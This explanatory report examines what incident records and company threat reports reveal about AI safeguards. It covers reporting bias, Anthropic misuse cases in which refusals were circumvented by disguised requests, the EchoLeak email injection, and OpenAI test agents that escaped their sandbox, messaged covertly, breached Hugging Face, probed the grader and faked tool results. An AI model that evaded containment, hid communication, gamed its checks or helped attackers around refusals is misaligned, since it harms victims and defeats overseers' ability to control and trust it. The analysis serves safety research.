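A record can still reveal something about a safeguard by accident. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a rental platform's data and caused a 30-hour outage. It mentions that the agent also deleted the company's backups, because their loss was part of the damage. The summary doesn't say whether the agent needed anyone's permission to delete data.

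### Asking companies directly

Researchers might expect to learn more by collecting incidents from companies as well as newspapers. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones into a set of 32 AI security incidents. Bieringer and colleagues compare nine collections and list only this one as drawing on anonymous reports.

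Grosse and colleagues complain that published incidents lack crucial information about the company and the AI application, so it is often unclear how to prevent a repeat. They did find that many of the incidents stemmed from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. Many victims may therefore have had no relevant defence for an attacker to circumvent, in which case their incidents provide little evidence of how strong such defences are. For direct attacks on AI, Grosse and colleagues conclude that access control "may provide some mitigation".

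*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey, asked organisations whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems and, separately, which protective approaches they used, with "Fail safe plans" and "human in the loop" among the options. As with field I2.6, an organisation could tick "Fail safe plans" without saying whether the plan had helped, though it could volunteer this when describing its worst case.

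### Do two people record the same thing?

Even when a source does describe a safeguard, two people may record it differently. Bieringer and colleagues put a number on the agreement between the three authors who coded five incidents. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of different labels they used between them. If A and B are the two sets of labels,

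J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index is 0 if the coders have no label in common and 1 if their labels are identical. Suppose two coders each give an incident six labels, and five of them match. Together they used seven different labels, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. Bieringer and colleagues found an average of 0.71, with individual incidents ranging from 0.65 to 0.78.

This is good agreement for a form with open answers, but it is weak evidence about the safeguard fields. The average covers the whole form, and the paper gives no separate figure for I2.5 or I2.6. The coders disagreed most about how to classify harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Two coders also match perfectly if they both enter "unknown" because the source doesn't mention a guardrail, but that match gives the reader no information about the guardrail.

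Agreement between people and ChatGPT was lower, at around 0.55. Two coders who each used seven labels and had five in common would score about the same, because they would share five of nine distinct labels (0.56). Bieringer and colleagues conclude that language models should only support human coders. They don't name the version of ChatGPT, and current models may do better.

The OECD's monitor alone had more than 16,600 entries by July 2026, which makes it very tempting to automate the coding of incident records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' risk disclosures, used language models as coders and lists possible misreadings among its limitations. For safeguards, the most damaging misreading would be to record that there was no guardrail when the article just doesn't mention one, because an automated coder could repeat the error across thousands of records.

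### Why the missing answers are not a random sample

An event can contribute to an estimate of how often the safeguards in the registry failed only if somebody makes it public and the account mentions what the safeguard did. Both depend on whether the safeguard worked, so the information is not missing at random. If it were, 97 records would be enough for a rough estimate.

Kumar and colleagues note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". If a filter blocks a prompt injection in the shop's e-mail, for example, the only trace may be a line in a log that nobody reads. Their registry fits this pattern. Of its 487 records, 285 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and a researcher who fails to get past a guardrail usually has little to publish. The other 202 are attacks seen in real use, or failures without an attacker. Only 23 of those 202 ended without harm to a real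 party, and luck may explain some of them.

Secrecy and embarrassment also give companies reason to keep quiet about their defences. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, attributes poor reporting to hesitant organisations and a lack of incentives. Lawsuits could force companies to disclose the facts, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that many cases are settled out of court, which leaves the public record incomplete.

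Some of the bias in incident records makes safeguards look better than they are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results while they appear to work normally. A guardrail that misses such a failure leaves as little public trace as one that works. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases by the research organisation METR, likewise cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

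### How a good guardrail can look like a bad one

A calculation with invented reporting rates shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a chatbot, and its guardrail stops 900. The public hears about 1% of the attacks that the guardrail stopped and 50% of those that succeeded. The public would then hear about 9 stopped attacks and 50 successful ones, so the guardrail would appear to have stopped about 15% of attacks instead of 90%.

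| | Stopped | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 |
| Share reported | 1% | 50% |
| Reports | 9 | 50 |

The record then contains 59 attacks, and the attacker got past the guardrail in 50 of them, or about 85%. The true rate is 10%, and this gap arises without anyone lying or making a coding error.

In general, let b be the true share of attacks that succeed, r₁ the share of successful attacks that become public, and r₀ the share of stopped attacks that do. Then

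recorded share = b × r₁ / (b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₀).

If the two reporting rates, r₁ and r₀, are equal, they cancel and the record shows the true share of attacks that get through, however few attacks people report. The error comes from the ratio between the rates, which is 50 in the example, so collecting ten times as many records in the same way would not correct it. A record that shows 85% could equally come from a guardrail that really lets 85% of attacks through, if people report all attacks at the same rate.

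Trends are unreliable for the same reason. If a new law led companies to report every successful attack, while the guardrail and the 1% stayed the same, the record would contain 100 successes and 9 failures. The share of recorded attacks that succeeded would rise from 85% to 92%, and the guardrail would seem to be getting worse.

The second filter can have the opposite effect. An article about a stopped attack will normally mention what stopped it, since that is the news, but an article about a leak may not mention guardrails. If only a fifth of the 50 reports about successful attacks mention the guardrail and all nine reports about stopped attacks do, the usable record has ten successful attacks and nine stopped ones. The recorded share of attacks that succeeded is now 53%, although the guardrail and the attacks are the same. To correct such a figure, an analyst would need to know how many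 attacks the guardrail stopped, and normally only the operator can count those.

Kumar and colleagues give a real example of how misleading the raw numbers can be. Among their 336 main records, a real party suffered harm in 54% of the cases with fully autonomous agents, but in only 8% of those where a person had to approve important actions. This gap is poor evidence that human approval prevents harm, because 23 of the 25 approval cases are disclosures and demonstrations, in which researchers seldom harm anyone. The other two, the only ones from real use, both ended in harm. When the authors gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosures, demonstrations and real events, the figures were 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. Human approval may still work well, but the registry data aren't enough to tell, and the authors warn that even the adjusted figures rest on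 too few cases.

### What the records can still support

Incident records are much better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that nobody can get past a certain guardrail, even if we don't know how many attacks the guardrail stopped. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* describes incident reports as valuable because they help people identify new risks and improve their mitigations. Aviation uses reports in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety and states that its reports cannot show how often incidents occur.

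The records can also reveal gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. All the cases are prompt injections, and they cover three of the registry's twelve types of target: coding agents, browser agents and office assistants. The registry also contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing material without being asked. InjecAgent has no cases of this kind, so a guardrail could pass all its tests without being checked against such failures.

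Kumar and colleagues suggest covering such failures with tests that vary an agent's workload, permissions and means of recovery, with no attacker involved. The recovery tests would also exercise fail-safe measures. We can't use the 92 records to decide how many of these tests to write, because the number of records depends on which failures people chose to publish.

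## What happened to the defences when people attacked or misused AI systems?

An AI company can see parts of an attack that journalists cannot, such as which requests its model refused and when the company closed an account. Some companies publish threat reports about misuse of their own services, and these are among the few public documents that show what state a safeguard was in. The reports describe refusals that attackers got around, account bans that came late or did not last, and some defences that held.

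### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude Code, a programming tool based on the company's Claude models, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and, in a web summary, says it is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

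The attackers got past the first defence, Claude's training to refuse harmful work, by misrepresenting the purpose of the tasks to Claude. Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took, but the company concedes that the deception worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign.

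Anthropic then used account bans as a fail-safe. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In one example in the report, Claude needed only one to four hours to find a weakness in a target, get in and explore the internal systems, and in another it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents. If Anthropic didn't find an account until the tenth day, the attackers could have used it to repeat either sequence many times after the first alarm. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were or whether any intrusion happened during those ten days.

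The bans also affected only the group's use of Claude. Anthropic has evidence that the attackers passed their access to victims' systems to other teams, who could have continued without Claude. The company doesn't say whether the victims removed the intruders.

No intrusion was confirmed at the other 25 or so targets, but this does not show that a safeguard worked. Their own security may have held, the bans may have come before the attackers got to them, or Anthropic may have been unable to confirm an intrusion that did happen. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Nobody designed this obstacle as a protection, and a more reliable model would remove it.

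After the attack, Anthropic improved the classifiers that screen for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. Like other corrective actions, these changes don't show what the old classifiers did.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers demonstrated a weakness, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. A crafted e-mail could make Copilot send out a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Kumar and colleagues list EchoLeak in their registry as a demonstrated weakness because nobody has documented harm to a customer. The title of the research paper they cite describes EchoLeak as a "real-world" exploit. Both descriptions are defensible, since the weakness was in a live product but the documented attack was a demonstration.

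Copilot's defences, whatever they were, did not stop the demonstrated attack. Kumar and colleagues don't describe those defences, Microsoft's repair or how long the weakness had existed, so a reader can't tell whether the relevant defence was absent, switched off or circumvented. Customers escaped harm, as far as anyone has documented, because the people who made the attack work were researchers, not because a safeguard stopped it.

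Only five of the registry's 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved documented harm to a real party. One of the five also concerns Copilot, whose cache returned the contents of private code repositories along with secrets that still worked. The other cases may have caused harm that nobody documented. If a criminal had found EchoLeak first, a victim would have had little reason to notice, because the attack didn't require them to click on anything.

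### Nine refusals in ten

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, GTG-30006, an Iranian attacker with free accounts in 16 single-person organisations wanted software to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker concealed the purpose of the work.

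The attacker still got the software, including a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. The 90% refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people in Iran were protected. It covers only the requests that were easiest to recognise, and Anthropic gives no rate for the disguised ones. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say when the work began, how it noticed the work, or whether the software reached any victims. It says the attacker used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live operations.

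In a second case, GTG-14021, accounts with links to Chinese police and state security bodies used Claude for "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on the subject, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which included monitoring their movements and summoning them for questioning. In a linked operation, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

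Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases. The two failures probably need different fixes, because the model detected the problem in the first case but nothing detected it in the second. In the first case, the model initially refused but later complied, so the developer has to make the refusal last.

### A ban that lasted a few days

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It investigated despite the block because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

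The investigators found a platform that supplied AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform got around the regional block by hiding where its traffic came from. At the end of the investigation, also in May, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic.

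The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform from new subscriptions under new identities and had rerouted sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code because the operator presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later papers from the same chikungunya research, so the classifier that blocked the grant application did not stop all assistance with the project.

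The classifier blocked the application it was designed to catch, and the blocked request led Anthropic to the platform. But the research continued, and Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the report in September. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists. It also doesn't say how long the platform had operated before May, or whether the other models answered the requests that Claude would have refused.

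### Defences that held

The clearest defensive success in the 2026 report involved GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that wanted access to a Claude model before its release. The group stole API keys (codes that let software use a company's models) from a firm that supplies services to the AI industry, then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. According to Anthropic, the group tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, and all of them failed.

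The supplier's defences failed in the same case, so the attackers could run their work on other people's accounts. Anthropic doesn't say which of its own controls stopped which attempt. Some attempts may have been bound to fail even without a safeguard, but there were more than a dozen, so it seems unlikely that all of them were.

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform, GTG-54009. The operator was sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had earlier described a similar product whose later stages included infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into devices. Anthropic found the operation at the pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used those later stages against real targets. Claude had already done some of the sorting when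 it should have refused, so the ban was a fail-safe that took effect after the model's refusals had failed. The ban may have prevented the worst harm, but it did not undo the loss of privacy.

Refusals also blocked particular requests within operations that otherwise continued. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources and continued the propaganda.

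Some defences worked on the model they protected, but users did the work on a less protected model instead. A researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger models blocked this type of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have given. In another case, employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. When the safeguards degraded the results, they switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

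Bans can easily get too much credit. Anthropic says it disrupted a network of about 70 fake news websites "before it could build an authentic audience". By then, the network had published at least 8,913 articles, and most of those that Anthropic identified had attracted little attention. Anthropic also says in the report that influence operations often fail to reach real audiences, so the network might have remained obscure without the ban.

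### What a company means by "disrupted"

WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had "blocked efforts by bad actors" to misuse its models. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case. Readers can't tell from "blocked" or "disrupted" whether the company acted before or after the harm.

A suspected Russian espionage group, for example, had already used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics. Banning an account is awkward when its keys have been stolen, because the account belongs to an innocent customer and the attacker's requests are mixed in with the customer's own.

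Banning an account sometimes comes too late to disable a harmful product, because the product already works without the account. An independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not stop its deployment, as Anthropic acknowledges. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, although safeguards blocked many of its requests. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. The group's one known test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, but nothing in the report links the failure to Anthropic's safeguards.

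Fast response times can be equally misleading because they leave out the time before a problem is discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path to several Anthropic models that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers that blocked dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

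### Can outsiders check these accounts?

Security researchers complained that they could not verify the GTG-1002 report. CyberScoop quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, who objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file names that other organisations can search for in their own systems. He also said that the attackers' techniques were "off-the-shelf" and that the report left little room for outside validation. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an information security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on a University of Melbourne website, also criticises the lack of indicators of compromise.

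Other critics doubted how independently the AI had worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported scepticism about this figure. The day after publishing its account, Anthropic corrected its description of Claude's peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no logs to check either version.

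Anthropic does not appear to have answered the critics publicly. According to Digitpatrox, the news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and received no reply. The 2026 threat report includes indicators for many of its cases, which addresses part of the criticism for later attacks but doesn't help anyone verify GTG-1002.

The criticism about indicators is fair, but publishing them would not have shown what happened to the safeguards. A company that found one of the listed addresses in its own logs would have evidence that the attack took place, but it still couldn't tell how many requests Claude refused, what the classifiers flagged, or when Anthropic first received a warning. That information is in Anthropic's logs, so an outsider would need access to them or an auditor with access.

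The 2026 cases also have some outside support. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report on one of the Russian group's methods, and that the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the propaganda in the Central African Republic. This makes it much more likely that the operations were real but, as before, it doesn't show how often the safeguards worked.

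Outsiders can run a few simple tests of an AI system's defences. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* reports that its writer asked Claude Code for a hacking program and got a blunt refusal. The refusal shows that the defence existed and was active at the time, but Claude's response to one person's honest request is weak evidence of how it responds to a state-backed group that lies to it.

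It makes some sense to trust a company more when it admits an embarrassing failure, as Anthropic did when it reported that Claude wrote code to help a banned operator get around refusals. But an account of a dramatic attack also advertises what the model can do, which is why one researcher quoted by Digitpatrox dismissed the GTG-1002 report as "marketing guff". Claims that defences held are the hardest to verify, because a company benefits from making them and few outsiders have evidence to contradict them.

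Even an honest company can report only what it notices. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators found them. The total excludes accounts that both missed, so it doesn't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, raises a similar doubt about incidents in which Anthropic's models overstepped during tests. The earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months.

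The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical misuse. The companies' published cases therefore can't show how often refusals and bans work, and neither can the public incident records.

### The cases by safeguard state

| Case | Safeguard | State | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude's training to refuse | Circumvented | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
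| GTG-1002 | Account bans | Partly effective | The group lost its accounts, but may have kept access to victims' systems |
| EchoLeak | Copilot's defences | Absent, switched off or circumvented | A successful demonstration, with no documented customer harm |
| GTG-30006 | Claude's refusals | Partly effective | The attacker obtained spying software |
| GTG-14021 | Claude's refusal of a weekly report | Circumvented | Guidance that named ten citizens |
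| Chikungunya platform | Regional block | Circumvented | Dozens of scientists gained access |
| Chikungunya platform | Biology classifier | Held against the grant application | The research continued, with some later help from Claude |
| Chikungunya platform | Account bans | Partly effective | The operator returned within days |
| Bird flu research | Classifiers on stronger models | Held | The researcher got limited help from weaker models |
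| GTG-50020 | Protection of the unreleased model | Held | The group never gained access to it |
| GTG-54009 | Account ban | Partly effective | The operation ended at the pilot stage, after some profiling |
| Open access path to Mythos Preview | Biology classifiers | Absent or switched off | The model ran without them for about two weeks |

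## What happened to the defences when AI agents acted outside their limits?

An AI agent can break into other organisations' systems without an attacker directing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic's agents breached three organisations during tests, and in September another OpenAI model reached the internet without permission. The developers controlled both the agents and the defences around them, so they can say much more about those defences than the victim of an ordinary attack can.

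### The test behind the Hugging Face breach

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes the defences. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without direct internet access. They fetched software from an internal store called Artifactory instead of public sites. Network controls restricted outgoing traffic, and a tool monitored the research systems for suspicious activity.

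OpenAI had deliberately left out the safeguards it uses in its commercial products: classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions before the agent takes them. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a classifier that blocks hacking would have spoiled the measurement. The choice was reasonable, but it left only the sandbox and the monitoring to contain the agents.

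Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Some tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. Many agents therefore had a long time to work and no legitimate way to succeed.

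Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the software store. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

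### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff and tools noticed the agents' behaviour several times, beginning more than six weeks before the breach.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and unauthorised internet access | No intervention described | Reached outside sites through the store again on 4 June |
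| 27 June | The monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Kept control of the store until early July |
| 5 July | An alert after the store broke down led to signs of a takeover | OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it | Reached the internet again on 8 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Responders began stopping tests five and a half hours later | Took over more of OpenAI's systems before the tests stopped |

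Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The clearest example is the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network, but they let the test continue. A record that said only that monitoring was "in place and effective" would describe the tool accurately but mislead readers about how much protection it gave.

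Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it or understand its significance when OpenAI dealt with the takeover of the store on 5 and 6 July.

The rebuild was a fail-safe. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and started a fresh copy of the store. Three early attempts to reach outside sites through the new store failed, and the company let the tests resume on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new store had gone online, agents reached the internet again by a different route.

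Wiping the store deleted the old messages but did not change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the internet access existed, and a later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Agents set up a new board on the day they got back online. Restoring a compromised system therefore also requires checking whether the model learned from the compromise.

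The store's protection against outside access was circumvented, while isolation between the agents was closer to absent. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the store's makers did not design it to keep users' activity separate, and ordinary permissions were enough to leave messages there. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the store. Because the controls were meant to keep agents off the internet by any route, "circumvented" describes the case as a whole better than "held".

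### Hugging Face detects the attack first

From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They also stole passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling a single worker to administrator-level control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym.

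Some of Hugging Face's defences slowed individual agents. On 10 July, the platform rejected some agents as bots, and some datasets required approval to open. The system also denied permission to a GPT-5.6 agent that had broken into one worker and tried to read further secrets. But agents shared what they found, so stopping one gave little protection if another had a better key.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the intrusion to a system that uses a language model to sort through security signals. The system connected several signals, none of which was decisive alone. The company closed the weaknesses, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It cut off the agents on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers.

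Hugging Face does not say when the first signal appeared. After the attack, it improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". The attack fell on a weekend, so a warning may have gone unread at first.

The attack had already shrunk by the time Hugging Face ended it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists roughly 17,600 recorded actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped together at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven agents they rated as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. They suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but they don't know what it was.

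The unexplained stop does not count as a fail-safe that worked, because nobody has shown that a safeguard caused it. It also didn't end the breach, as the remaining agents copied Hugging Face's source code almost a day later. But without it, Hugging Face would probably have faced many more agents on 12 and 13 July, and its response might look less successful.

Guardrails on commercial language models hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyse the attackers' log with these models, but the guardrails blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The company says this is not an argument against guardrails in general, and advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves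 ready before an incident.

### Containment at OpenAI a week later

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's agents had been locked out for about four days, and OpenAI didn't know they had been involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's contact to 16 July instead.

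OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine outside their sandbox and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders could have prevented much of this by acting on the alert at once.

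On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which is how the companies learned they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running that day, cut off access to the store, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI thus contained the agents seven days after Hugging Face had shut them out, and 55 days after agents had first reached the internet through the store.

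The shutdown took several more days. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July the company found and stopped another version. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

OpenAI also had a near miss inside its own network. Agents replaced a trusted software image in the store with one they controlled, and any test that loaded it would have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any test loaded the image, but it doesn't say a safeguard prevented it.

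### Would the missing safeguards have stopped the agents?

OpenAI argues that its commercial safeguards would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test of how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software used in its commercial products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' work to the model that reviews risky actions, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked. The company's new monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

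These results are plausible, and Wijk and colleagues also think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. But the results are preliminary, and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards when it already knew what to look for. A flag is also weaker evidence than a block. OpenAI's staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the agents still reached Hugging Face, so another alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the tests.

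It is also hard to tell how much the hundredfold reduction would have limited the harm. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would leave about seven. Seven agents might never have found each other, and the attack might not have happened. But a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone, and a single agent developed the first method of extracting data. When agents share discoveries, the damage depends heavily on the most successful one, so it need not fall in proportion to the number of attackers.

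### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags.

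The agents went to great lengths to defeat that check, but OpenAI had not installed it, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. The disagreement affects which repair would help. Hiding the answers better would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but would do little about agents that already have the answers and want to know how their work will be checked.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents altered their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a harmless command, but the result came from a different, hidden command. The cases they found were small tests, but the researchers can't rule out subtler cases.

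Both statements may be true if OpenAI means that nobody changed a log after it was written. An unchanged log can still be misleading if the result it recorded was false. This kind of tampering could make a failed safeguard look as if it had worked.

The outside investigation could not settle the questions about safeguards because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and OpenAI's response. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and the events of 19 July. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long.

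OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But OpenAI had hired them to help with its response, so they are closer to it than an independent investigator would be. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigations of such incidents to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active.

Even so, the two reports contain far more information about safeguards than ordinary incident records do. OpenAI lists which defences were on and which were off, gives the time of many events to the minute, and admits that its staff decided against stopping the test. Readers can therefore tell whether a detector failed or gave a warning that nobody acted on.

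The reports still don't show how often the sandbox worked. OpenAI mentions unsuccessful attempts but gives no total. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands, so most never joined the message board. Those agents can't be counted as ones that the sandbox stopped, because many may have had solvable tasks and no reason to test it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes address both the circumvented defences and the slow response. High-risk code must now run in a more strongly isolated environment with two independent layers of network controls, so agents should no longer escape through a single faulty service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems.

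The new rule for alerts is probably the most important change for cases like that of 27 June. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. If the alert points to a serious security breach, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, staff could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

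If responders had applied the 30-minute limit to the 12:03 alert on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule still relies on people to answer alerts promptly and classify them correctly. In August, OpenAI was working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

Monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. The original monitoring requirement covered training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later extended it to all use of its more capable Astra model with tools.

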